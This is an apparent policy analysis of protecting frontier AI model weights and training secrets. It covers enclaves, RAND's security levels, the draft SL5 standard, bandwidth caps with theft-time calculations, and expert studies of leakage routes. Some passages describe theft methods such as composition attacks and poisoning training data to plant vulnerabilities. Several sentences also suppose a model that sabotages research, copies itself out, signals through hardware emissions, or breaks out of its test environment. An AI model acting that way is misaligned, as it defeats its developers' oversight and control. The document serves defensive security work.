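The most practical objection is that a developer needs its weights outside the enclave to serve customers. Participants in one online discussion debated whether this makes it impossible to protect the weights from states. An optimist argued that because the US government uses Anthropic's Claude to process classified information, the servers it runs on must be secure enough to protect the weights. A sceptic replied that the government's copy is probably fairly secure, but that Anthropic keeps the same weights in many other data centres. To stop doing so, the sceptic said, Anthropic would have to close its consumer business and lose 99 per cent of its income. The sceptic gave no source for that figure, but the argument does not depend on it.

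The optimistic side then conceded that nobody could secure publicly sold models, and proposed protected servers only for advanced internal research. The other side replied that even this was not yet feasible, because building the infrastructure would halt a company's frontier training for months, if not years.

The narrower proposal has some merit. IFP reports that leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve the public, so most of a company's chips could run inside an enclave. Each set of weights might leave after a few weeks, but training methods, and any model the company judged too dangerous to sell, could stay longer.

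Nobody in the discussion offered a construction schedule to support the claim about halting training. The claim is plausible for a company that has to rebuild its existing clusters. A company that builds a new site and keeps training at the old one does not have to stop, although it cannot use the new chips elsewhere while engineers test the security. Getting electricity to a site could take much longer than securing it. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could require between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, and a government estimate that new transmission projects take about ten years on average.

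### Lost research speed

Even a finished government enclave would slow research, which is one reason Thiergart prefers a private one. Critics fear that the United States would lose the lead over China that the enclave is meant to protect.

The disagreement depends on how likely theft is and how much moving to an enclave would delay development. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months. For a rough calculation, suppose that a theft would wipe out the whole lead, that the enclave would certainly prevent one, and that moving there would delay development by *d* months. If the probability of theft without an enclave is *p*, the expected lead is 8 × (1 − *p*) months without the enclave and 8 − *d* months with it, so the move is worthwhile when *d* is less than 8*p*. A one-in-two chance of theft would justify a delay of up to four months, but a one-in-ten chance would justify less than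 one month.

The assumptions overstate the enclave's benefit, since no building stops every theft and a thief still needs chips to run and improve a stolen model. They also count the delay only once, whereas a slower daily pace adds to it every year. Harris and Harris would reply that *p* is close to one. "Until we've secured the labs," they write, "there is no lead for us to lose." On that view, almost any delay short of the full eight months is worth accepting. People who object to the lost speed usually assume a much lower *p*, and would do better to argue about that number directly.

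An enclave would not prevent distillation either. IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. If that is even roughly right, a developer could spend months moving into an enclave, and distillation could still reduce the US lead by nearly as much as the theft the developer feared.

### Lost staff

Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, which they consider a security risk. Thiergart, by contrast, treats the industry's dependence on foreign staff as a reason not to classify the work. Some of the people excluded from an enclave would leave for competitors or return to China, taking what they know with them, so a hasty move into an enclave could cause some of the leakage it was supposed to prevent.

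Nevo's point that most staff never need the full weights partly answers this objection. Congress could also choose a looser rule. The House accepted an amendment, listed by the House Republican Cloakroom, that would bar nationals of certain countries from the non-public parts of national laboratories but exempt lawful permanent residents and authorised laboratory staff. An AI enclave with similar exemptions would keep more of its researchers but accept more risk of espionage. This compromise may be better than either extreme, but judging it requires knowing how many key researchers are permanent residents, which companies do not usually publish.

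A project led by the Pentagon would also have trouble hiring. Harrigan's amendment would require annual reports on how many staff leave and how Pentagon pay compares with private pay. It would send staff to AI companies and research laboratories for at least 90 days to keep their skills current. These provisions suggest he expected much of the expertise to stay in industry.

### Power concentrated in government

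One objection is that whoever controls the enclave decides who may use what could be the most capable AI model in the country. Harris and Harris favour much deeper government involvement, but they warn that existing checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power. They want safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked, and a plan for eventually sharing its benefits with ordinary Americans.

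NSPM-11 gives critics a reason to doubt that such safeguards would last. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which the military depends. This is reasonable for a system in use on a battlefield, but in a government enclave it could leave a developer who objected to how officials were using its model with no way to turn the model off. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

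Supporters can answer that leaving development to private companies also concentrates power. IFP warns that a company that automates its own research could keep to itself models far more capable than any the public can use, and gain a large advantage in commerce, hacking or persuasion. They can add that officials, unlike a company's directors, at least face courts and elections.

A company could keep its power under a government enclave. If one developer ran the enclave under contract, it would share control of the best model with the state, and competitors might have neither the contract nor access to the facility. The contract could require both the company and the state to consent before anyone ran a model, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. It would have to resolve the conflict with section 2(c) in advance, because the company's veto would offer little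 protection if it disappeared once the military came to rely on the model.

### Less outside scrutiny

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter calling on the government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI research. People in a classified programme could still sign such a letter, but they could not freely explain what they had seen at work. If the training had been classified, Harris and Harris would also have found it harder to collect their warnings, because some of their conversations with researchers could have been crimes. Those researchers told them about weak security while, according to one former researcher, companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

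Some oversight would remain under classification. Cleared inspectors and members of Congress could examine the project, and the executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders already see little of unreleased models, so with classified training the government might learn more about them and the public only slightly less. But few inspectors or congressional staff know how to judge a frontier model, and they could not ask experts without clearances to check their conclusions.

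A partial remedy is to keep weights and training methods secret but require the project to publish its safety tests and serious incidents. IFP already recommends public reporting on automated AI research and legal protection for whistleblowers at private companies, and Congress could extend both to a classified project. The project could then disclose, for example, that a model had tried to break out of its test environment without explaining how to build the model.

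## What security standards require of an enclave for model weights

People who propose classified training mostly discuss who would run an enclave, but two documents cover how to build one. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels that are now a common scale for AI security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned the highest level into draft requirements for a network, a building, its chips and its staff. They wrote for companies, so they describe a private high-security enclave, but most of the construction would be the same if the government classified its contents.

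### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others require a state's resources, such as reading the faint electromagnetic signals from a computer or sending soldiers to seize the building. The researchers kept a method on the list if they found a real case of it, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

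RAND's report "Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. Experts scored each of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed against an average technology company. They rated eight of the methods infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company needs to pay for defences against those eight only if it fears attacks by states.

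Each security level describes the protection needed against one class of attacker, and includes everything required at the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
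| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data leaves, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

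By definition, a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas a system at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

Under RAND's version of SL5, the company must keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies it uses to serve customers. Nobody may enter the room unsupervised. Key hardware needs a formal proof that its design is correct, and the company must either make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. The model must take the same time over every answer so that an attacker learns nothing from the delays. Security comes before keeping the service running, so an engineer may not plug in an outside laptop even to diagnose a critical fault on the isolated network. The protection must match what the government requires for Top Secret information about intelligence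 sources.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. The experts it consulted agreed on the lower levels but split on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. RAND combined these views into benchmarks, which it warns are not a complete standard. A company that adopted every SL5 measure would be relying on informed opinion, which is less reliable than a tested design.

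### What the draft standard covers

The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology hosts Thiergart's SL5 Task Force. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. The web edition, SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on 4 June but is still version 0.1, with the same architecture and list of unsolved problems.

The draft is a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. Later versions will map the remaining measures onto existing high-security rules, including the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret data. A company could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 without reaching SL5.

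The attacker in the draft is an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's. They work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access that their state has built up over decades. To the weights, which were all that RAND dealt with, Thiergart and colleagues add the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, which an enemy could poison, and the model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation. Each company decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered models" that need this protection.

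Thiergart and colleagues assume that the enclave's user is a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The protected network supports only training and internal use, which avoids the problem of serving customers outside the enclave. A company that wanted to sell access to a covered model would still face that problem.

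### The isolated network and the weight enclaves inside it

The outer layer is an air-gapped network for AI research that can connect several data centres and offices. The draft mentions San Francisco as a possible office location, so engineers would not have to move somewhere remote. Every computer on the network must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened space built to the government's rules for SCIFs. The same building may also contain "Black Zones", with ordinary computers that have no path to the protected network.

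The outer network contains smaller sealed sections called weight enclaves. Each enclave contains only the machines that work directly on a covered model's weights to train the model, run it, adjust it or study its internals. Each occupies a single building. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new training method. She writes the code on the outer network, where she can run untested programs on confined machines and weaker models. To try it on the covered model, she has to submit the code for testing. Once it passes, the company signs it cryptographically, and the chips in the weight enclave run only signed code. She cannot change the code inside the enclave as she goes, because the draft prohibits interactive programming there.

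Requiring signed code would be a large change for many researchers. RAND had already noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users full access to the weights, which breaks the rules even at SL3. The research slowdown that critics fear would also be easiest to measure for signed code, since a company could count the hours between writing a program and running it.

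An intruder may be able to steal the weights by combining or repeating signed programs that are each safe to run once. For example, if an approved program reads one weight, an intruder who can run it a trillion times can read out the model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current systems lack a way to prevent it. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, or that engineers could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify that no block leaks the weights, alone or together with others.

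### How long a thief would need to copy one terabyte

Hardware on a weight enclave's outgoing line lets data leave only slowly. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to choose the speed limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and they list the right threshold among their open questions.

An example therefore needs an assumed figure. RAND offers one in its advice for SL3, where a server that holds weights might send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. A one-terabyte model contains 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, so copying it takes

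1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years.

An uncapped connection of 10 gigabits a second would carry the same file in about 13 minutes.

A thief may not need the whole file. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, the thief can round it to 4 bits and still have a model that performs decently. Rounding shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes and cuts the time needed to steal it to 71 years. Many large models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which are used for any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Stealing a quarter of the rounded copy would take 18 years. For such reasons, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size.

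The harder problem is that 400 kilobytes an hour is very little for a company whose AI models do much of its research. Suppose 1,000 AI agents run inside the enclave, each writing 50 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes per token. Together they would produce 200 kilobytes a second. A cap high enough to let all of that out would also let an intruder who took over the line remove the rounded copy in two weeks.

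| Outgoing speed | Whole model (1 TB) | Rounded copy (250 GB) | A quarter of the rounded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, uncapped | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 200 KB a second, everything 1,000 agents write | 58 days | 14 days | 4 days |
| 2 KB a second, the same output cut by 99 per cent | 16 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 400 KB an hour, RAND's example | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

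How useful the cap is thus depends on how much the company can trim before anything leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the models' intermediate reasoning, sending out summaries instead of raw results, or having the covered model write only a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. A 99 per cent cut may be realistic for agents that reason at length and report briefly, but it would be much harder for agents that write large programs.

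The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The numbers above suggest that whether a cap is workable depends on the company. Fifty researchers who read test results could probably work under a tight cap, but a thousand busy agents could not.

The cap also has to apply to the enclave as a whole. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month and limiting the number of accounts, perhaps to 50. Fifty accounts could then remove 600 gigabytes a year, enough for two rounded copies of a one-terabyte model. The same guidance suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a model of that size. The draft standard avoids this conflict by capping total output across the boundary,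 however many people use the enclave.

A bandwidth cap remains useful after other defences have failed. An intruder who has a trusted employee's password, controls a machine inside the enclave and has evaded the monitoring software must still send the weights over the same slow line. Because the limit is in the hardware, she cannot raise it with software. Most other defences must either keep her out or detect her, but the cap slows her even if nobody ever detects her. Sending the weights would take years, and in that time the company may find her by accident or the model may become obsolete.

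A cap on outgoing data does nothing against someone who carries a disk out of the building. The draft requires companies to use encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves, so a spy would study those deliveries and the people who hold the keys. A cap also doesn't protect small secrets, since a few lines describing an algorithm would pass through in under a second. Thiergart and colleagues also state that the method depends on models being much larger than the output people need from them. If a future model were both dangerous and small, companies would need another defence.

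### Paired encryptors between sites

The company has to encrypt traffic twice where the outer network runs between buildings, using two devices from different manufacturers connected in series. If a spy knows of a flaw in one, or has bribed someone at the firm that makes it, the other still protects the data. Both must pass the third of four levels in the US government's test for encryption hardware. The NSA certifies better devices for secret traffic, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

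Any cable carrying a weight enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone must also run through a hardened, alarmed conduit. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, so the private standard is stricter here than the government's. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link, however many encryptors it has, can withstand a state's best efforts.

### The building

The construction rules come from ICD 705, the ODNI directive on SCIFs, and its technical standards. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous shell. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. All equipment is wired, and there are no cameras, microphones or video calls in a Red Zone. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers,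 and within five if they are not. A running cluster cannot be locked in such a container, so a data centre would presumably need the five-minute response.

Red Zones also need protection against electronic eavesdropping, known by the codeword TEMPEST. Computers emit weak radio signals and disturb their power supply, and a spy nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from either. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around the room and separate power conditioning. Racks that process covered models need their own shielded cabinets, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels across most radio frequencies, so that only one ten-billionth of the signal's power escapes. The cabinets would also block any messages that an advanced model might learn to send by varying its hardware's emissions.

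Commercial data centres seldom have anything like this. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls unless a site holds classified information.

The government wrote its SCIF rules mainly for rooms where people handle secrets. They fit a training cluster badly because it needs a huge amount of power and cooling, and every pipe, duct and cable has to pass through the shell without leaving a gap. Thiergart and colleagues think the SCIF directive may need to be updated and supplemented with rules for AI data centres. For now, they ask companies to apply only the parts that suit the threat. Soundproofing, for example, adds little in a hall full of fans, but it matters in an office where researchers discuss how to train the next model. They have not decided whether racks need the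 full 100 decibels, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### Chips that keep secrets from their own computer

Each group of AI chips is connected to a host machine, an ordinary computer that loads programs, moves data, and can normally read the chips' memory. An intruder who controls the host can then copy the weights without attacking the chips.

The draft would have the chip treat its host as potentially hostile. Weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally, then encrypts them again before returning anything to the host. The chip keeps its keys in a part that the host cannot reach, and encrypts what it sends to other chips. Before it receives any data, it must prove cryptographically which chip it is and what software it started with. Because the weights must be readable during calculation, the chip also needs physical protection, which might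 include erasing sensitive data if someone tries to open it.

No chip on sale does all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to keep their memory private. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the owner doesn't have to trust the host's processor, but companies would have to persuade manufacturers to add the features early in the design of a new chip, several years before delivery.

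Progress here has been slow. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, which protects data during computation, should be the next step for protecting weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what the field should do, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which RAND had also recommended, came eighth. Some people involved in the ranking are employed by Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but that gives them no obvious stake in these two items.

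### Two people at all times

The draft divides staff into five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. Only a custodian may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians and employees one level below custodian, needs a custodian beside them throughout, and the company must log what they do. Sensitive operations on the weights, such as making a copy, need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. A spy would therefore have to recruit both approvers or deceive one of them.

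These rules seem to conflict with the plan for remote offices. Every terminal on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, including those in San Francisco. Taken literally, the escort rule requires each researcher at such a terminal either to pass the same vetting as a custodian or to have a custodian watch her all day. A company with hundreds of researchers would then have hundreds of custodians, and the top level would no longer be small. The Task Force describes the levels more fully in a separate document, but the standard probably needs one rule for offices and a stricter one for the halls that hold weights.

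Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless only a few tens of people were authorised to access them, while others thought so small a group unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's guidance for SL3 allows 100 people to run programs on the weights through a capped connection, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

### What makes the enclave private

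Three changes adapt the government's SCIF rules for a company. The rules cover "SL5-protected information" instead of classified information. The company's chief security officer or site security manager, rather than an intelligence agency, accredits the building. The company also does its own vetting instead of requiring a government clearance.

The vetting imitates the US government's clearance process. Employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for clearance applicants, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully consult. For the two highest levels, it also interviews the employee and people who know them. Custodians repeat the vetting every 13 months and accept limits on what they may do after they leave. Employees at the middle levels must report their travel and any foreign contacts to the company.

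Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They call it the closest a private company can come to government clearances, but say a company may still need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law to achieve the security they describe. A spy may have a clean employment record and loyal friends, and a company cannot check an intelligence agency's files. State privacy laws, such as those in California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

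They also have no agreed way to vet foreign citizens to the same standard as Americans. A company must therefore either exclude foreign researchers, which gives up a main advantage of a private enclave, or admit them on weaker evidence.

Self-accreditation also raises a concern about conflicts of interest, which the draft lists as an open question. A chief security officer who refuses to approve a building may delay a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the people who want that run set the officer's pay. An outside assessor with no stake in the schedule would help, though the draft does not require one. Government accreditation would remove this conflict, but the developer would have to accept the legal conditions that come with it.

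### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave has to fit in one building, but developers increasingly want to train a model across several sites at once. Those sites have to exchange weight updates during training, and for a one-terabyte model, a single full exchange can be about a terabyte. Any limit on outbound data low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also block these exchanges.

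The draft proposes carrying the data on encrypted disks. Weight enclaves could not pass a model's weights to each other over a network, whereas the three national laboratories did so with their prototype. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and combine their results once a day, but they concede that training across sites may be impossible under their rules. A company that follows the draft may therefore need all the power for a training run in one place, which would make a suitable site even harder to find.

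### Screening what comes in

An isolated network still needs text, code and other data from outside, and an enemy can hide an attack in them. A foreign intelligence service might publish thousands of web pages that teach a model to leave a vulnerability in any security software it writes. If a company trained a model on those pages and later used it to maintain its own defences, the service could create a vulnerability in those defences without breaking into the network.

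Under the draft, incoming data waits in a separate staging area while automatic filters examine it. Flagged data goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The filters are the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available ones are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and they require companies to fund research in the hope of a breakthrough. The draft also calls for records of which filter version checked which data, so that companies can scan the data again when the filters improve. Rescanning is sensible, but it may come too late for a model that has already trained on poisoned data.

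Version 0.1 of the draft also has no measures designed specifically for a model that tries to sabotage its developer's research or copy itself out. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider, and many of the defences against spies would hinder it too.

### The 2028/2029 target and the six-month switch

The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, perhaps slightly later than Thiergart hoped in May 2025. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and does not expect them to work under the full rules from the start. The Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the switching time as three to six months.

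Nobody can build a shielded data centre or design a new chip in six months. The building, the chips and a group of vetted custodians would have to be ready before the decision, so a company pays for much of SL5 without knowing whether it will use it. The company would spend the six months on the remaining changes, such as cutting outside connections, moving weights and starting to enforce the rules on signed code.

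The SL5 Task Force thinks that, unless something changes, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for automated research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028.

### Where developers stand now

The unconfirmed Financial Times report placing OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 is still the best available estimate. The SL5 Task Force says only that current industry best practice falls short of SL5. No developer appears to have publicly rated itself on the scale. Developers have some reason not to, since a low rating would encourage attackers and worry customers.

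OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft standard, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not mean they endorse it. A company at SL3 would still be two levels below SL5. RAND advises finishing one level before spending on the next, except for measures with long lead times, which are the ones the draft standard lists.

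Work on an official standard is less advanced. For a July 2026 workshop on AI data centres, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST has also released a first draft of an analysis of AI data-centre security, which identifies gaps and proposes basic measures, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

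### Testing whether the requirements work

An inspector could check compliance with much of the SL5 draft using instruments. She could measure how much signal escapes from a shielded cabinet, try to send data faster than the cap allows, and test whether a chip rejects an unsigned program. The draft requires companies to test a sample of chips in this way before accepting them, and to stage attempts to smuggle data out. Passing these tests would show that the parts meet their specifications.

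Establishing whether the parts together would stop a state is much harder. A hired team of attackers might have 20 people and three months, while the attack described in the standard involves the equivalent of 1,000 people and several years. A break-in by the hired team would reveal a real weakness, but a failed attempt would not show that the enclave could withstand the larger operation. Vetting is even harder to test, because the company cannot know how many spies passed it undetected.

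The draft standard lists what companies should build and what inspectors should check. Its claim that such an enclave could withstand the most capable states rests on the judgement of the experts who wrote it, and no published test yet supports it. Experience will not quickly show whether the claim is true either. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company that has detected no theft cannot conclude that none took place.

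## What an expert study found about protecting algorithmic secrets

A cap on outgoing data could keep a model's weights inside an enclave for decades, but it would not stop a short description of how to train the next model from leaving. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five security levels from RAND's earlier work on model weights to algorithmic secrets, which they call "insights". They think companies can make useful improvements at every level. To stop the most capable states, though, a company might have to control where its researchers travel and even where they live.

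### A page against a terabyte

A one-page description of a training method contains about 500 words, or 3 kilobytes. A one-terabyte model is more than 300 million times larger. Under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, sending out the page would take 27 seconds, while sending out the model would take 285 years. Even a training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, is only 2 megabytes and would take five hours.

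Tightening the cap doesn't help. To delay the theft of the page by a year, the company would have to limit everyone in the enclave to sending out a combined eight bytes a day, about one word. Research would stop, and a spy could still memorise the page and walk out.

The most valuable secrets can also be small. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

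A company can keep weights on a few servers, but a training method may exist simultaneously as code on a laptop, a design document, slides for executives, a chat thread and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Securing one of these leaves the others exposed. An enclave also can't protect ideas that are visible in the finished product once it is released. For example, anyone who used an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, could see that the approach existed.

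### What a stolen method is worth

A thief who learns a training method can apply it to every later model, while stolen weights provide only one finished model. But using the method requires chips, data and capable engineers.

To show how large an effect better methods can have, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a historical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In that paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (2^(12/8)). The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

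Later estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, first author on the eight-month estimate, gave a best guess of around ten times a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher figure for how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once another model has reached it.

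The disagreement affects how much a thief would gain. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and its whole lead comes from better methods. If methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, stealing them would help the thief as much as multiplying its computing power by *r*^(8/12).

| Estimate | Gain per year | Value of stealing an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 1.4 times the computing power |
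| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 3.3 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 4.6 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | 15 times |

The rows measure somewhat different things, and the higher ones probably overstate what a spy could gain from ideas alone. Ho now suspects that most of the improvement came from better training data. RAND's definition of an insight includes a new way of cleaning data but not the data itself, which a spy would have to steal or rebuild separately.

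The eight-month estimate implies a total gain of 22,000 times, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than 100 times at small scales. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as computing power grows: the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. They extrapolated well beyond the scales they tested to get their largest figures. If they are right, a stolen method may be worth much more to a state with large data centres than to a small company. Researchers published both changes openly, so the historical rate is weak evidence of how much a company gains by keeping its methods secret.

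### Twenty experts and 44 ways to steal a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. They interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for known methods of attack and defence.

The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could use each method and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders'. When a large gap suggested that a draft security level was too weak or stricter than necessary, the researchers adjusted it.

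The final list has 44 methods, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier report on weights. The six new ones are:

- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing a secret out of an employee in friendly conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

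Most of these need little equipment. The study cites a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experts worried most about attacks that work through people, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

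The experts' judgement is good evidence that these routes exist and that certain defences address them. Although their specialities ranged from hardware to recruiting spies, they agreed strongly on the importance of vetting staff and dividing up secrets. But nobody measured how often AI secrets leak by each route, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether an attack works half the time or one time in fifty. The full scores are also missing from the appendix where the report says they appear, so outsiders can't see how divided the experts were about any one method.

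Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is a better guide to how spies might operate than to how much a defence would slow research. The experts also split by profession over shielded and soundproofed rooms, perhaps because each group recommended what it knew best. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

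### The five insight security levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company protecting its secrets also has to protect its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. It may still choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
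|---|---|
| ISL1 | Experimental models kept off the public internet, monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, security training, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements, no personal devices, background checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two people for access to the most sensitive secrets, shielded rooms, travel limits, remote work only from approved sites |
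| ISL5 | Buildings to SCIF standards, cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work, nobody in two of the top compartments, possibly on-site housing |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect many developers to have the first two levels in place already. They compare ISL3 to what defence contractors do. They think companies may need government help and years of preparation for the top two levels.

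The study illustrates the levels with a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on those data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, the summary passes through a monitored channel, and the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. At ISL4, two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

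At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who aren't cleared to see the technical content pass on her request, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a disk. She can't ask a quick follow-up question. If the recipe and the data interact in a way neither team expected, perhaps nobody will notice. The study acknowledges that strict separation is especially hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

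Dividing researchers into compartments limits how much a single leak reveals, but it does not make a leak less likely if the number of people stays the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 researchers know all of a company's methods and that each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. Dividing the researchers into 25 compartments of 20 leaves that figure unchanged. But the chance of a leak from any particular compartment is only 2 per cent, and a single leak reveals one part of the company's knowledge instead of all of it.

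### Why the researchers have to work inside

Sella Nevo, a co-author of the study of algorithmic secrets, noted that most researchers rarely need the full weights, so an enclave for weights can leave them outside. An enclave for secrets has to include the people who invent, program and debug the secret methods, because they can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. At a frontier developer, they could number in the hundreds.

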